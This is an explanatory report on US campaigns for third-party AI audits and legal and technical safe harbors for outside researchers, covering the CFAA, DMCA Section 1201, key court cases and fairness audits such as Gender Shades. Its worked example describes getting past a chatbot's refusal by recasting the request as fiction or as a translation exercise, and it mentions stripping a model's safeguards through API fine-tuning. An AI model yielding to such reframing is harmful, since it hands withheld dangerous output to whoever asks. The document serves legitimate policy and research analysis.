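# Campaigns for Independent AI Audits and Legal Protection for Outside Researchers

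## What outside testers need and what stands in their way

A third-party AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the company that developed it, against a stated standard or claim, by someone other than the developer or its customer. Independent evaluation is a broader term that also covers outside testing without such a standard, such as a researcher studying how a chatbot behaves. Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. Campaigners in the United States want more of all these kinds of testing. They also want legal protection for people who test without a company's permission, a demand that goes back to 2016 lawsuits over research on online platforms.

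The campaigners come from three camps, which disagree about which AI risks matter most. Fairness researchers study discrimination and other present harms of automated systems. They typically ask questions like whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Security researchers look for exploitable weaknesses in software, whether or not they were invited to. They might ask whether a stranger can trick an AI assistant into leaking its user's email. Frontier-safety organizations worry mainly about catastrophic misuse or loss of control of the most capable models. They want to know, for example, whether a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

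AI companies test their own systems, and some invite outsiders to test before a release or run access programs for researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call these efforts laudable but inadequate. Outsiders mostly cannot reproduce the internal results, the company chooses who gets access, and applicants without contacts there may never hear back. Part of their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who were deterred entirely by the obstacles.

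### Levels of access

What a tester can find out depends partly on how far into the system she can see. From shallowest to deepest:

1. A public account. She types questions into the same app as everyone else and reads the answers.
2. A programming interface, or API. Her own software sends the questions, so she can ask thousands. Some companies also let API customers train a model further on their own examples, and researchers have used that to strip out a model's safeguards without the company noticing.
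3. Deeper views of the output. A language model scores the possible next fragments of text before the system picks one. With those scores, or the probabilities that follow from them, a tester can see how close the model came to a different answer. In 2024 OpenAI showed API users the top five.
4. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. With these she can run a copy on her own machines, where nobody can close her account. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason why so much red teaming used Meta's Llama models.
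5. Internal documents and staff: training records, unpublished test results, engineers who can explain a decision. This is the level for questions about the company's conduct as well as the model's, and an outsider ordinarily needs the company's cooperation to get there.

An ordinary account or a basic API gives testers black-box access, meaning that they can only send inputs and see outputs. This complicates even simple tests. When a commercial chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model, a separate input filter, or the app around them, and Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell which. The company may also change or retire the model during a study.

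### Contracts and accounts

Anyone who opens an account must accept a contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its consumer services outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid users to extract output automatically, get round rate limits, or "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, the contract for businesses and programmers, also bans bypassing limits and safeguards. The company has good reason for such a clause, because someone coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent looks much the same in its logs whether she means to publish a paper or to poison people. But the ban applies to researchers too, and in 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the published research on AI vulnerabilities.

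Some terms of service also expose users to legal or financial consequences. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, but either side may still ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service. An organization that accepts the terms, such as a university, also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs, as far as the law permits, if the organization's use of the service leads a third party to sue.

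The company wrote these rules and can waive them, for everyone or for researchers who meet its conditions. Nobody else has to agree.

Losing an account is a separate and, in practice, more common worry, because a company can suspend a user without going to court. OpenAI may do so for a breach of its terms, to comply with the law, or because someone's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. The user can appeal to its support team. By 2024 Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of an artist who showed that Midjourney's system reproduced existing images. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email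 addresses made it hard to start again. However, they describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

Here too, only the company can remove the obstacle. A promise not to sue does not remove it, because the company could still suspend a researcher's account.

### Civil suits

Two federal statutes worry researchers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against unauthorized access to computers. It grew out of a 1984 act whose House report cited the film *WarGames*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023). The provision that matters for AI testing makes it unlawful to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or in excess of authorization, and so obtain information from a "protected computer". Courts read "protected computer" to cover practically anything connected to the internet, including an AI company's servers,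 so whether a tester violates the provision depends on whether the access was authorized.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, but Congress never defined "authorization." In 2021 the Supreme Court said the question is whether a person can or cannot enter a given part of a system, and compared this to a gate being up or down. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this reading "appears to foreclose" liability, in many respects, for merely breaking terms of service. It also notes that the Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can ever count as a gate.

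Under the civil provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015), a company that sues must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, unless it can point to a graver harm such as physical injury or a threat to public safety. The cost of investigating and responding to the incident counts toward that total, so a few engineers' work could reach $5,000 in days.

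The other statute is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998 to protect digital locks on copyrighted works. It applies to AI because software is a copyrighted work. Under the text reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, to circumvent a lock can mean to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the plaintiff proves no actual damage. The permanent exception for security testing requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator, so it doesn't protect researchers who test without permission.

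It is unclear how much ordinary AI testing Section 1201 restricts. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant three-year exemptions, refused one for AI research, concluding that the researchers' troubles came from companies' control of their platforms and not from the statute (Federal Register, 2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the reasoning as somewhat reassuring. In the Copyright Office's view, using prompts to get around a model's safeguards does not by itself violate Section 1201, and neither does opening a new account after a ban or evading a rate limit. Breaking encryption to study bias probably would still violate it.

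A company can promise not to bring either kind of claim, but that promise does not stop others from suing. Section 1203 of the copyright statute lets "any person injured" by a violation of Section 1201 sue, and that could include a copyright holder who has never dealt with the researcher.

### Criminal law

Violating either statute can also be a crime. A first CFAA offense of obtaining information carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. Section 1201 violations are criminal only when they are willful and for profit, and nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from the criminal penalties.

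A company cannot waive prosecution, but it can remove an element of the crime by publicly authorizing a kind of testing in advance, because the CFAA applies only to access that lacks or exceeds authorization. Template safe-harbor statements therefore include explicit wording that the company considers the research authorized.

Prosecutors can also choose not to bring charges. Under a charging policy the US Department of Justice announced in May 2022, the government "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research, as quoted in Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions*. The department added that breaking terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges. One of its examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, a standard way to test for discrimination.

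The policy binds only federal prosecutors. All fifty states have their own computer-misuse laws. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the policy also has no effect on civil claims. It replaced a 2014 policy, and a later administration could replace it without asking Congress, so a lasting guarantee would need a statute.

### Good faith, disclosure and safe harbor

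The department's definition of good-faith research has become the usual starting point, even for people who think it is too narrow. Researchers must access a computer only to test for, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. Finding a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify. Researchers must also work in a way "designed to avoid any harm" to individuals or the public, and use what they learn mainly to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer.

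The camps disagree over what counts as a "security flaw." A trick that makes an assistant leak email clearly qualifies, but a hiring tool that marks women down has no security hole and may be working as its developer intended. Longpre and colleagues therefore extend the definition to cover any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by several of the same people, argues that security researchers can rely on company promises, settled customs and the Justice Department's policy, while researchers on AI safety and trustworthiness have nothing comparable.

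Vulnerability disclosure is one of the settled customs. The person who finds a flaw reports it promptly to whoever can fix it and keeps the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. A company's published version of these rules, called a vulnerability disclosure policy, lists which systems people may test, how to report flaws, and what to do if they find somebody's private data (stop, report it, and delete the copies).

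A legal safe harbor is a promise that a researcher who keeps to set conditions will not face a lawsuit or, if the promise comes from the state, prosecution. HackerOne, which hosts vulnerability-reporting programs for other organizations, offers its clients one standard statement for security research and another for AI research. The AI statement covers such things as unintended outputs and attempts to get past safeguards. HackerOne advises that a company should not be the only judge of good faith and should not withdraw protection afterwards. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" to judge good faith, so researchers had to rely on the goodwill of a company their findings might embarrass.

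Under a technical safe harbor, a company promises either not to suspend or restrict a good-faith researcher's account or to restore her access on appeal. This is harder for a company to grant than legal protection, because a court can judge good faith months later with the full record, while a company monitoring live traffic has to decide during what may be an attack. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their 2024 proposal would have universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or have an open appeals process correct mistakes afterwards.

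### One researcher, one chatbot

A researcher who pays for ChatGPT might want to know whether it scores job applicants differently by sex and whether it will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen.

Suppose a researcher tests an OpenAI model for sex bias by pasting in twenty pairs of invented résumés, identical except for the name. Nothing in OpenAI's list of forbidden acts plainly covers this, but twenty pairs are too few to show much. To detect a gap between a 50% and a 45% acceptance rate, with the usual error margins and two independent samples, she needs roughly 1,600 applications from each sex. If she writes a script to feed them through the website, she breaks the ban on automatic extraction and risks losing her account. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act looks weak because OpenAI gave her access, and a breach of terms alone would not meet the Justice Department's standard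 for charges. She could instead use the API, which exists for automated use, but she would then be testing the model under a different contract and without the app that the public uses.

Next she asks about the pathogen, and the chatbot refuses to answer. She hasn't bypassed anything yet, but a series of such questions may already look like a risk of harm, which is grounds for suspension. AI companies watch for this. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, describes a team that monitors use to enforce the policy.

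A tester learns little from a model's refusal of a blunt question about what a determined person could get it to say, so she rewrites the request as a scene from a novel, and then as a translation exercise, until the model answers. This clearly breaks the company's ban on bypassing safeguards. In the Copyright Office's view, it does not violate Section 1201. Whether a safety filter is a "gate" under the CFAA is unsettled, and a company with a large legal budget could make her argue that question in court.

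OpenAI suspends the researcher's account, which also stops the résumé study because it ran on the same login. She can appeal. If she instead signs up again under another name, she breaks the rule on accurate registration details, and the CFAA claim against her gets stronger because the company has now told her to stay out.

A legal safe harbor that covered AI research would protect her from OpenAI's own claims over the script and the rewritten prompts, provided she kept to its conditions. She would need a technical safe harbor to get the account back. The 2022 policy for prosecutors fits her pathogen test better than her résumé test because, of the problems the two tests look for, only a failed safeguard looks much like a security flaw. If she then asked an image generator for pictures that are illegal to create, OpenAI's permission would not protect her. In some jurisdictions the request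 itself can be a crime, whatever her reason for making it.

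## Court fights over testing online platforms, 2016–2022

Years before the public could test chatbots, fairness researchers ran into the same rules on job and housing websites. They wanted to know whether these sites treated people differently by race or sex, and they could borrow an old method called paired testing. In a paired test, two people with matching qualifications, one Black and one white, ask the same agent about the same homes, and the organizers compare the answers. US law has long supported offline paired testing. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that housing testers can sue over discrimination, and in 1987 Congress created a program to fund groups that do the testing.

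Online testers have to invent people, and they usually need software to collect the results, a practice known as scraping, because copying thousands of search results by hand would take too long. Websites often forbid both. The ACLU of DC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016) includes a survey of twenty popular sites. All ten housing sites banned scraping and seven banned false information, while all ten job sites banned both.

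### Sandvig v. Barr

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint in June 2016 for four academics and a publisher: Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, and First Look Media Works, the nonprofit behind *The Intercept*. They sued the US Attorney General rather than the websites because they wanted a court to rule out prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

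Sandvig and Karahalios planned to test housing sites by writing a program that browsed the web like a person under several identities, or "sock puppets". Each puppet would first visit a property site and record what it was offered. Then one would spend several weeks browsing the way Black users tend to, according to published research and marketing statistics, while another browsed like a white user. Both would keep returning to the property site. Advertising networks profile people by their browsing, so if the networks were steering people by race, the site would start showing the puppets different numbers of homes, or homes in different places.

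Mislove and Wilson planned to test hiring sites, where recruiters search for candidates and get a ranked list. They would first run recruiters' searches on real profiles and check whether race, sex or age helped predict who ranked highest. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, so the researchers would then create fake candidates and have them apply for fake jobs. Every fake candidate would list the same nonexistent high school so that the researchers could filter out real candidates. They would give the jobs titles like "This is not a real job, do not apply" and delete everything afterwards.

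A visitor who breaks the terms on which a site grants access has arguably exceeded her authorized access, which the CFAA forbids. The Justice Department advised prosecutors in its own manual that such limits were "relatively easy to prove" when a site had written them down. The department had brought at least two cases on this theory, though none of the defendants was a researcher. In one case, the defendant had taken part in a hoax with a fake MySpace profile, and in the other, the defendants had used automated programs to buy up tickets. A repeat offense carried up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors did not have to show any harm. In their complaint, the plaintiffs also pointed out that some sites required advance permission for research, which meant a company could permit flattering studies and leave critical ones illegal.

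The websites also had reasons to object to fake accounts. *ACLU Suit Attacks Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to Investigate Website Discrimination*, a commentary critical of the lawsuit, warned that bots creating fake registrations could distort companies' data and disrupt their business. The researchers' precautions addressed much of this concern in their own studies, but a right to create fake accounts would also have covered less careful people.

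The government argued that the researchers faced no real threat, and noted that they had already done this kind of work without being charged. The head of the department's computer-crime section then testified that it was not "impossible for the Department to bring a CFAA prosecution" on similar facts, although he did not expect one. His testimony helped persuade Judge John Bates to let the case go ahead.

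In March 2018, according to the ACLU of DC's case page, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016), the judge ruled that the statute did not cover most of what the plaintiffs wanted to do, but did cover creating fictitious accounts on job sites. Only Mislove and Wilson's free-speech claim survived. Two years later, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), he ruled that the statute did not cover those accounts either.

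Bates concluded in 2020 that a person accesses a computer "without authorization" only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password prompt, that checks whether she has a right to enter. Mislove and Wilson would be logging in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves, and paying where a site charged. Bates rejected the government's view that a single condition on a home page was enough of a barrier. He reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning that they are about to commit a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law, he wrote, "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". He added that courts should read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, especially if the broader reading might violate the First Amendment.

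Bates noted in his ruling that breaking a site's terms could still have consequences in civil law. He did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter would make further visits to a public site unauthorized, because nobody had sent one. He also did not decide whether a tester could log in with a real company's details, as Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder. Because he found that the planned research was not a crime under the statute, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the researchers had a First Amendment right to test.

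Sandvig said in the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules 'Big Data' Discrimination Studies Do Not Violate Federal Anti-Hacking Law* that it was "a relief to hear that my research is not a crime". But the ruling was one trial judge's opinion, and no order stopped the government from prosecuting, so the plaintiffs appealed in May 2020 even though they had won. They asked the appeals court to wait because the Supreme Court had just agreed to hear another case about the same wording in the law.

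### Van Buren v. United States

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money in an FBI sting to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and he was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The US Supreme Court reversed by a 6–3 vote in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

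Most of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion is about grammar. The statute defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to get information that one "is not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" to cover any limit on the circumstances in which someone may obtain information, including an employer's rule about purposes. Barrett read it to refer to the only method the definition had mentioned, using a computer one may access. On her reading, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks the law by getting into Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a bad reason. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren did not exceed his authorized access under this test, because his password opened the database.

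Barrett also thought the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people, including those who use a pseudonym on Facebook. On this point she cited a brief from Karahalios and others about online civil-rights testing, and the testimony from *Sandvig* that a prosecution was possible. The *Sandvig* plaintiffs dropped their appeal a week later.

A company suing under the CFAA must show a loss, and Barrett observed that the statute's definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms" such as corrupted files. This makes it harder for a company to sue over embarrassing findings when its servers are unharmed.

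The ruling left unclear what counts as a gate. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work both Bates and the Supreme Court cited, was puzzled by two of the Court's footnotes. One seemed to favor a test based on passwords and other credentials. The footnote before it left open whether a contract or policy can be a gate, which Kerr found hard to square with the Court's refusal to let a workplace policy decide the case. His best guess was that the justices had told courts to ask whether a gate was closed, but left lower courts to distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps". *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, a commentary from the American Constitution Society, also found it uncertain whether site terms or a cease-and-desist letter could close a gate. Its author, who regularly uses these research methods, was less worried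 than others who advise researchers, and expected courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly.

The Justice Department's charging policy of May 2022 partly settled the matter for federal prosecutors. Under the old policy, which Barrett quoted, a case based solely on a breach of terms of service "may not be warranted". The new policy is firmer, and its example of fictional accounts on hiring sites closely resembles Mislove and Wilson's experiment. Still, it binds only federal prosecutors, and Bates had refused to treat their earlier assurances as adequate protection.

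### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs sold employers predictions about which of their staff might quit, based partly on data scraped from public LinkedIn profiles. In May 2017 LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ sued two weeks later to keep its access.

For five years hiQ mostly won. A trial court ordered LinkedIn to let it continue scraping for the time being, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld that order in 2019. The Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. As the law firm Goodwin (2022) explains, the court reasoned that a public website does not restrict access, so the idea of access "without authorization" does not apply to it. The ruling concerned a temporary order, not a final judgment, but it was the most favorable decision scrapers had received.

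By August 2022 hiQ was essentially defunct, and the trial court lifted the order protecting it. That autumn the judge ruled that LinkedIn could enforce its bans on scraping and fake profiles as contract terms. Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022) reports that the judge left some of hiQ's defenses for trial, including an argument that LinkedIn had waived its right to object.

The case ended without a trial. In a *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to delete its LinkedIn data and the software it had used to collect that data. It also accepted a permanent ban on automated collection from the site, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". LinkedIn therefore used its contract to keep hiQ away from pages that, in the Ninth Circuit's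 view, had no access barrier.

Unlike hiQ, a business that copied data on a large scale, a university team that creates a few dozen fake profiles does little damage that a court could order it to pay for. But the contract ruling did not depend on hiQ's motives, and Mislove and Wilson's plan would have broken both rules that the judge found enforceable.

hiQ also conceded that LinkedIn could establish civil liability under the CFAA, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. Bates had held that logging in with a tester account is no crime. The concession binds only hiQ, which was in no position to fight, and it is no precedent. But it shows what a company's lawyers might argue. hiQ made a similar concession under California's computer-crime statute.

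### X Corp. against its critics

After Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, the company brought this kind of claim against groups that had criticized it. In July 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the center had scraped the site in breach of its terms and used someone else's login to a commercial analytics service that held X's data.

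A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the center for what it had said. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Platform Research* page describes the decision as a win for free speech. The contract claim failed largely because X sought advertising revenue it had lost after the reports came out, and the judge attributed that loss to the reports, not the scraping. The CFAA claim failed because it lacked the technological harm that Barrett had described. X appealed.

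In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, in Texas over screenshots the group had published of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared there, but it said Media Matters had set up an account to follow only extremists and big advertisers, then refreshed the feed until it got the pairing it wanted. X's claims were business interference and disparagement, neither of which requires a CFAA violation or a breach of terms. In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

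The two trial-court rulings point in different directions. The Texas case is closer to AI red teaming than *Sandvig* is, because red teamers also look for rare bad outputs, and a company can always reply that ordinary users would never see them. Researchers can answer that objection better if they report how many attempts it took to get the output instead of publishing only a screenshot.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

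Facebook could block researchers without going to court. On August 3, 2021, two months after *Van Buren*, it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. It also cut off their access to its programming interfaces, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). The researchers, who included Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, ran the Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the project copies of the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them.

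Mike Clark, a product director at Facebook, set out the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021). The volunteers had agreed to share their own data, but Clark argued that the extension also collected information about people who had not installed it or consented, and that it was built to evade Facebook's detection systems. Facebook had warned the team before the launch in summer 2020, and in October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop. The researchers also declined Facebook's offer of a data set on election-ad targeting, which Clark called more comprehensive than their own. Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app developer harvested users' data in the name of research. Clark said the company was acting in line with its privacy program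 under the FTC's order.

The researchers replied that the people who had not consented were advertisers. McCoy, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, called it cynical to invoke user privacy on behalf of "advertisers who have consented to making their ads public". Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is Eager to be the Arbiter of Truth About Itself* pointed out that Facebook kept the same information in its own public ad archive. Mozilla, which had audited the extension's privacy, said Facebook's justification was wrong. NYU's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back* reports that the FTC denied that its rules required the shutdown.

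The researchers had the stronger argument. Facebook's general point about consent is sound, since a browser extension can easily collect a friend's posts along with the ads, but it applies poorly to a study of published political advertising. The alternative data set was of little use for checking whether Facebook's disclosures were complete, because Facebook had assembled it, and better privacy protection could not fix that.

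None of this gave Edelson and McCoy a way to get their accounts back. *Van Buren* limited what the government could prosecute and what a company could sue over, but it did not require Facebook to keep anyone as a user.

### The Knight Institute's safe harbor

In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, wrote to Facebook on behalf of journalists and researchers and asked it to add a safe harbor to its terms, according to NFOIC's *Knight Institute Calls on Facebook to Lift Restrictions on Digital Journalism and Research*. Facebook's terms still banned scraping when the company shut out the NYU team three years later.

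By 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute wanted Congress to protect research and newsgathering about platforms from legal liability, as long as the project respects users' privacy and the integrity of the service. Alex Abdo, Ramya Krishnan and colleagues at the institute proposed this protection in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*. They reported that journalists and researchers had weakened their investigations to stay within platforms' terms, and had sometimes abandoned important projects.

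The protection would depend on what a researcher did. She would not need a university post or prior approval, and if the platform sued, a court would decide whether she had kept to the conditions. This suits journalists, who cannot realistically ask a company for permission to investigate it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives researchers vetted by regulators access to certain platform data.

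When researchers are judged afterwards, they start work without knowing whether a court will accept their privacy precautions, and if the precautions were inadequate, the harm is already done. Platforms would prefer to know in advance whom they are dealing with. But Cambridge Analytica, which Facebook often cites as a warning, is a poor argument for requiring credentials. The man who collected that data was a Cambridge University academic, so a rule based only on his job would have let him in. There would have been grounds to exclude him under a rule about conduct, because he took data about people's friends without those friends' permission and passed it to a political consultancy.

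Immunity from lawsuits would not by itself have saved the Ad Observatory's accounts, and Congress did not pass the proposal in any case.

### The law when chatbots arrived

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, eight days before the court entered the judgment against hiQ. By then, a researcher who only violated a website's terms had little reason to fear federal prosecution. She could still face a contract claim, an injunction or a charge under state law, and the company could close her account at any time. If the company had told her to stay off its site, it was unclear whether returning violated the CFAA.

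Chatbots worsened outside researchers' legal position in one respect. The Ninth Circuit's protection for scrapers covered pages that anyone could read without logging in, but ChatGPT required an account, so its testers were in a position closer to Mislove and Wilson's than to hiQ's.

The platform cases were also of little help to people who wanted to break a model's safeguards. The *Sandvig* researchers planned to lie about who they were and record what the website showed them. Comparing a chatbot's answers to two invented job applicants is much the same. But a researcher who tries to coax a chatbot past a refusal is seeking output the company has decided to withhold, and none of these courts had considered that kind of testing.

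## Two practices called "AI audit," 2018–2024

While the *Sandvig* plaintiffs were still in court, other fairness researchers began testing commercial AI products and publishing the results, naming the companies that made them. They called these tests algorithmic audits. From 2023, people worried about catastrophic risks also called for audits, but they mostly wanted to know whether a model could do something dangerous.

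### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known fairness audit, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested three products that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on existing benchmarks, the fixed sets of test examples that researchers use to compare systems. Such figures might not have helped much, because light-skinned people made up 79.6% of the faces in one leading benchmark and 86.2% in another.

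Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and that together covered a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk, and the researchers called the lower three grades "lighter" and the upper three "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through each company's programming interface, as any paying customer could, and counted the mistakes.

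The last column below comes from a second test in August 2018, which added two companies.

| Share of faces misclassified | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
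| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

A single overall error rate would have hidden most of this. Microsoft's product was wrong about only 6.3% of all the faces in 2017, and a company could have honestly advertised that number.

Image quality was one possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's product classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. They could not say why because they had only black-box access, but they suggested that dark skin might go along with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training data.

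They borrowed their method of publication from security research. In December 2017, about seven weeks before the results became public, they sent the three companies a draft that left out the companies' names. This gave the companies time to respond but no control over what was published.

*Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, which narrowed the gap between the groups. IBM had announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software reported more than 99% confidence.

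Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did much worse on darker-skinned women than Microsoft and Face++ now did. This suggests that naming a company prompts it to improve, but the evidence is weak because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they might have been improving just as fast. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their updates, which is stronger evidence. Neither company had received the test photographs, so they could not simply have trained their software on them.

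The improvement was confined to one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs and found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. Better accuracy also did not settle whether police should use the technology at all. IBM had tried to diversify its training data with Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over race and policing, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police.

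### Who counts as an outsider

Companies started to commission audits once audits could embarrass them. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who had sued for the right to test hiring sites without permission, audited the hiring company pymetrics under contract. They examined its code and tested the software on deliberately biased data, which an uninvited tester could not have done. But some of their co-authors were pymetrics employees, and when the company advertised a "third-party audit", many members of the research community objected in an open letter. HireVue, a competitor, hired an outside firm and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the report.

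Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe both cases in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the first broad survey of the field. They listed 438 people at 189 organizations whose work related to algorithmic audits, received 152 replies to a questionnaire, and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, told them that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

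Their recommendations included mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and notice to people being judged by an algorithm. They also wanted auditors to involve the communities most likely to be harmed and to consider reports of real incidents. A test like *Gender Shades* needs none of this, since it requires only photographs and a programming interface.

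*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looked for lessons in thirteen older audit systems, including those for financial statements, organic food and nursing homes. It compared how the systems choose targets, keep auditors independent, give them access, set professional standards and act on the results. All thirteen gave auditors some way to see information that the public could not. AI auditors usually had no such right, and some faced legal threats for collecting data themselves, as the German group AlgorithmWatch had from Instagram.

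Companies often object that outside access would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues replied that disclosure need not be complete or direct. They pointed to the government's face-recognition tests, in which companies let testers run their software through a special interface without handing it over. They also proposed a national system for reporting incidents, accreditation for auditors, a public register of results, and a board to oversee the auditors.

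They admitted that their evidence was selective, and some of it came from industries very unlike software. But it does include a warning for campaigners that an independent audit can still be unreliable or measure the wrong thing. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. Another found that posting restaurant grades had drawn inspectors away from more serious hazards.

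### New York's bias audits

New York City required some employers to get fairness audits. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law covers automated tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

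The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. The women's impact ratio is 28% divided by 40%, or 0.70, and the men's is 1.00. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. The tool would have to select 32 of the women to reach 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.70 and go on using the tool, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination suit.

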